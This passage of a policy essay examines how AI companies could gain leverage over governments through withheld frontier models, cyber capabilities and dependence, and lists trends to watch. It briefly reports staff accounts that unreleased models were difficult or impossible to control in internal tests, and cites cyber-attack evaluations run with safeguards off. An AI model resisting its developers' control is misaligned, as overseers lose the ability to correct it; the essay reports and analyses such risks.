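People who have stopped working can still use their votes to make a government serve them, as pensioners do. The Political Quarterly's summary of research on ageing democracies describes older voters as an electoral straitjacket. Governments keep inflation low to please them, even though this sometimes reduces jobs and wages, and spend too little on education and other investments in people.

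Hadshar doesn't expect Americans to lose the vote either. In the future she described to Qureshi, parties use biased AI systems from big technology companies to help choose their candidates. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, while a small group decides foreign policy and investments.

Pensioners' influence is only partly reassuring, because their governments still rely on human officials, police and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues stress that police and soldiers can refuse an order, which limits what a government can do to its citizens. No democracy has yet had both an electorate that mostly doesn't work and a police force that is mostly automated.

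### When would a lead be too large?

Hadshar worries that the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead, because each model would help build a better one. Rivals might then do the same and catch up, or the improvements might taper off.

Faster progress would make a given delay more serious. If rivals stayed three months behind the leader but progress became ten times faster, the gap would equal 30 months of progress at the old speed.

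For many tasks, more capable AI would add little to the providers' leverage. Once a model can read medical evidence accurately, a benefits agency loses little if someone else has a much better one. But in defending computer networks, a government has to keep up with its attackers. *Sovereign by necessity* reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a test based on 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so for about 20 of the flaws. A single provider could therefore become irreplaceable for cyber defence long before it became so for paying benefits.

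So far, no provider has that kind of lead over its closest rivals. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concludes more generally that if one company refuses on safety grounds, another will probably step in.

### Models that never leave the company

The public may not know how large the lead is, because companies have started keeping some of their strongest models to themselves. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, and that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small group of companies. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in September that it would release its Astra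 model widely but at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

Anthropic also disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and other work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release the model, which the company described as one of many exploratory versions.

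By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to the sources in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training them. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

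These accounts suggest that the companies are withholding models over safety concerns, not to pressure governments. But a policymaker may react to the lack of access whatever the reason.

A provider's leverage over a government that has never had a particular model would come from deciding who gets access next. Withholding the model wouldn't stop any office from working or take away an assistant that voters already used. Suppose a provider has an unreleased model that can find and repair flaws in power grid software, and offers it first to countries with what it calls a "predictable" liability regime. A minister might drop a liability bill to get her country early access. She would have trouble telling whether this was worth it, because she would have to rely on the provider's claims about what the model could do.

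A foreign government would have less to bargain with as well. It can normally threaten a company's local sales, but a model that isn't for sale has none. The developer could also use the model to look for loopholes in a draft law that a ministry had checked with a weaker model. The US government is in a better position because Anthropic promised in June to give it earlier access to new models.

Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves but sell products based on them, for instance in science. A health ministry could then buy a drug that such a model had designed, but the company would decide which diseases the model worked on.

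### Why the state's hand could get stronger

Hadshar told Qureshi that she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI never improved beyond its December 2025 level. Her profile also lists reasons why power might stay widely shared: AI may turn out less powerful than she fears, and voters, journalists and existing institutions would fight hard to keep their influence.

How widely cheap models could spread depends partly on the law. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive argues that they are harder to keep safe because a developer can't take them back or update their safeguards. Supporters of open models see this as an advantage, since no single company can control who uses them. A government that banned these models for safety reasons might become more dependent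 on the remaining providers.

States also control land, police and courts. As *Architecture Without an Architect* notes, they can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs on companies. This advantage would shrink if the police and army relied on models running on a provider's servers, but a government can insist on holding its own copies, as the Pentagon did.

As a provider becomes more important, the government also has more reason to control it. Spending £3 billion a year on a public backup system would make no sense if a cut-off would cost the country £200 million. If a cut-off would cost £200 billion, the system would be well worth the money, even if the risk were only 5 per cent a year. The government would also have a stronger case for imposing a duty to supply, or even for buying the company.

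This only works if the government acts before it is too dependent on the provider to risk a fight. A takeover might also fail to separate the state from the provider. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, Washington puts all American AI development under one council, and the companies' executives use their seats on it to gain more power. Hadshar also warned in her interview with Qureshi that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to abuse their power.

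### What to watch

| Trend | Would favour the providers | Would favour governments |
|---|---|---|
| Tax revenue | A few AI companies pay a large share | Many firms and workers still pay most of it |
| Labour's share of American GDP | Falls well below 60% | Stays near 60% |
| Price of AI | Stays far above the cost of running it | Falls towards that cost |
| Time an agency needs to replace a model | Grows as staff lose their skills | Shrinks as AI does more of the testing |
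| Gap between unreleased models and the best open-weight ones | Widens | Narrows |
| Where government models run | On the providers' servers | On computers the government controls |

Labour's share of GDP is a crude guide to the providers' power, because it could fall while dozens of AI companies competed fiercely. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

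Governments already collect most of the tax and wage data, and they could measure switching times by running drills. They can't measure the gap between unreleased and public models without the developers' help. A legislature could require developers to report what their internal models can do, and such a law would probably be easier to pass while the government can still manage without those developers.
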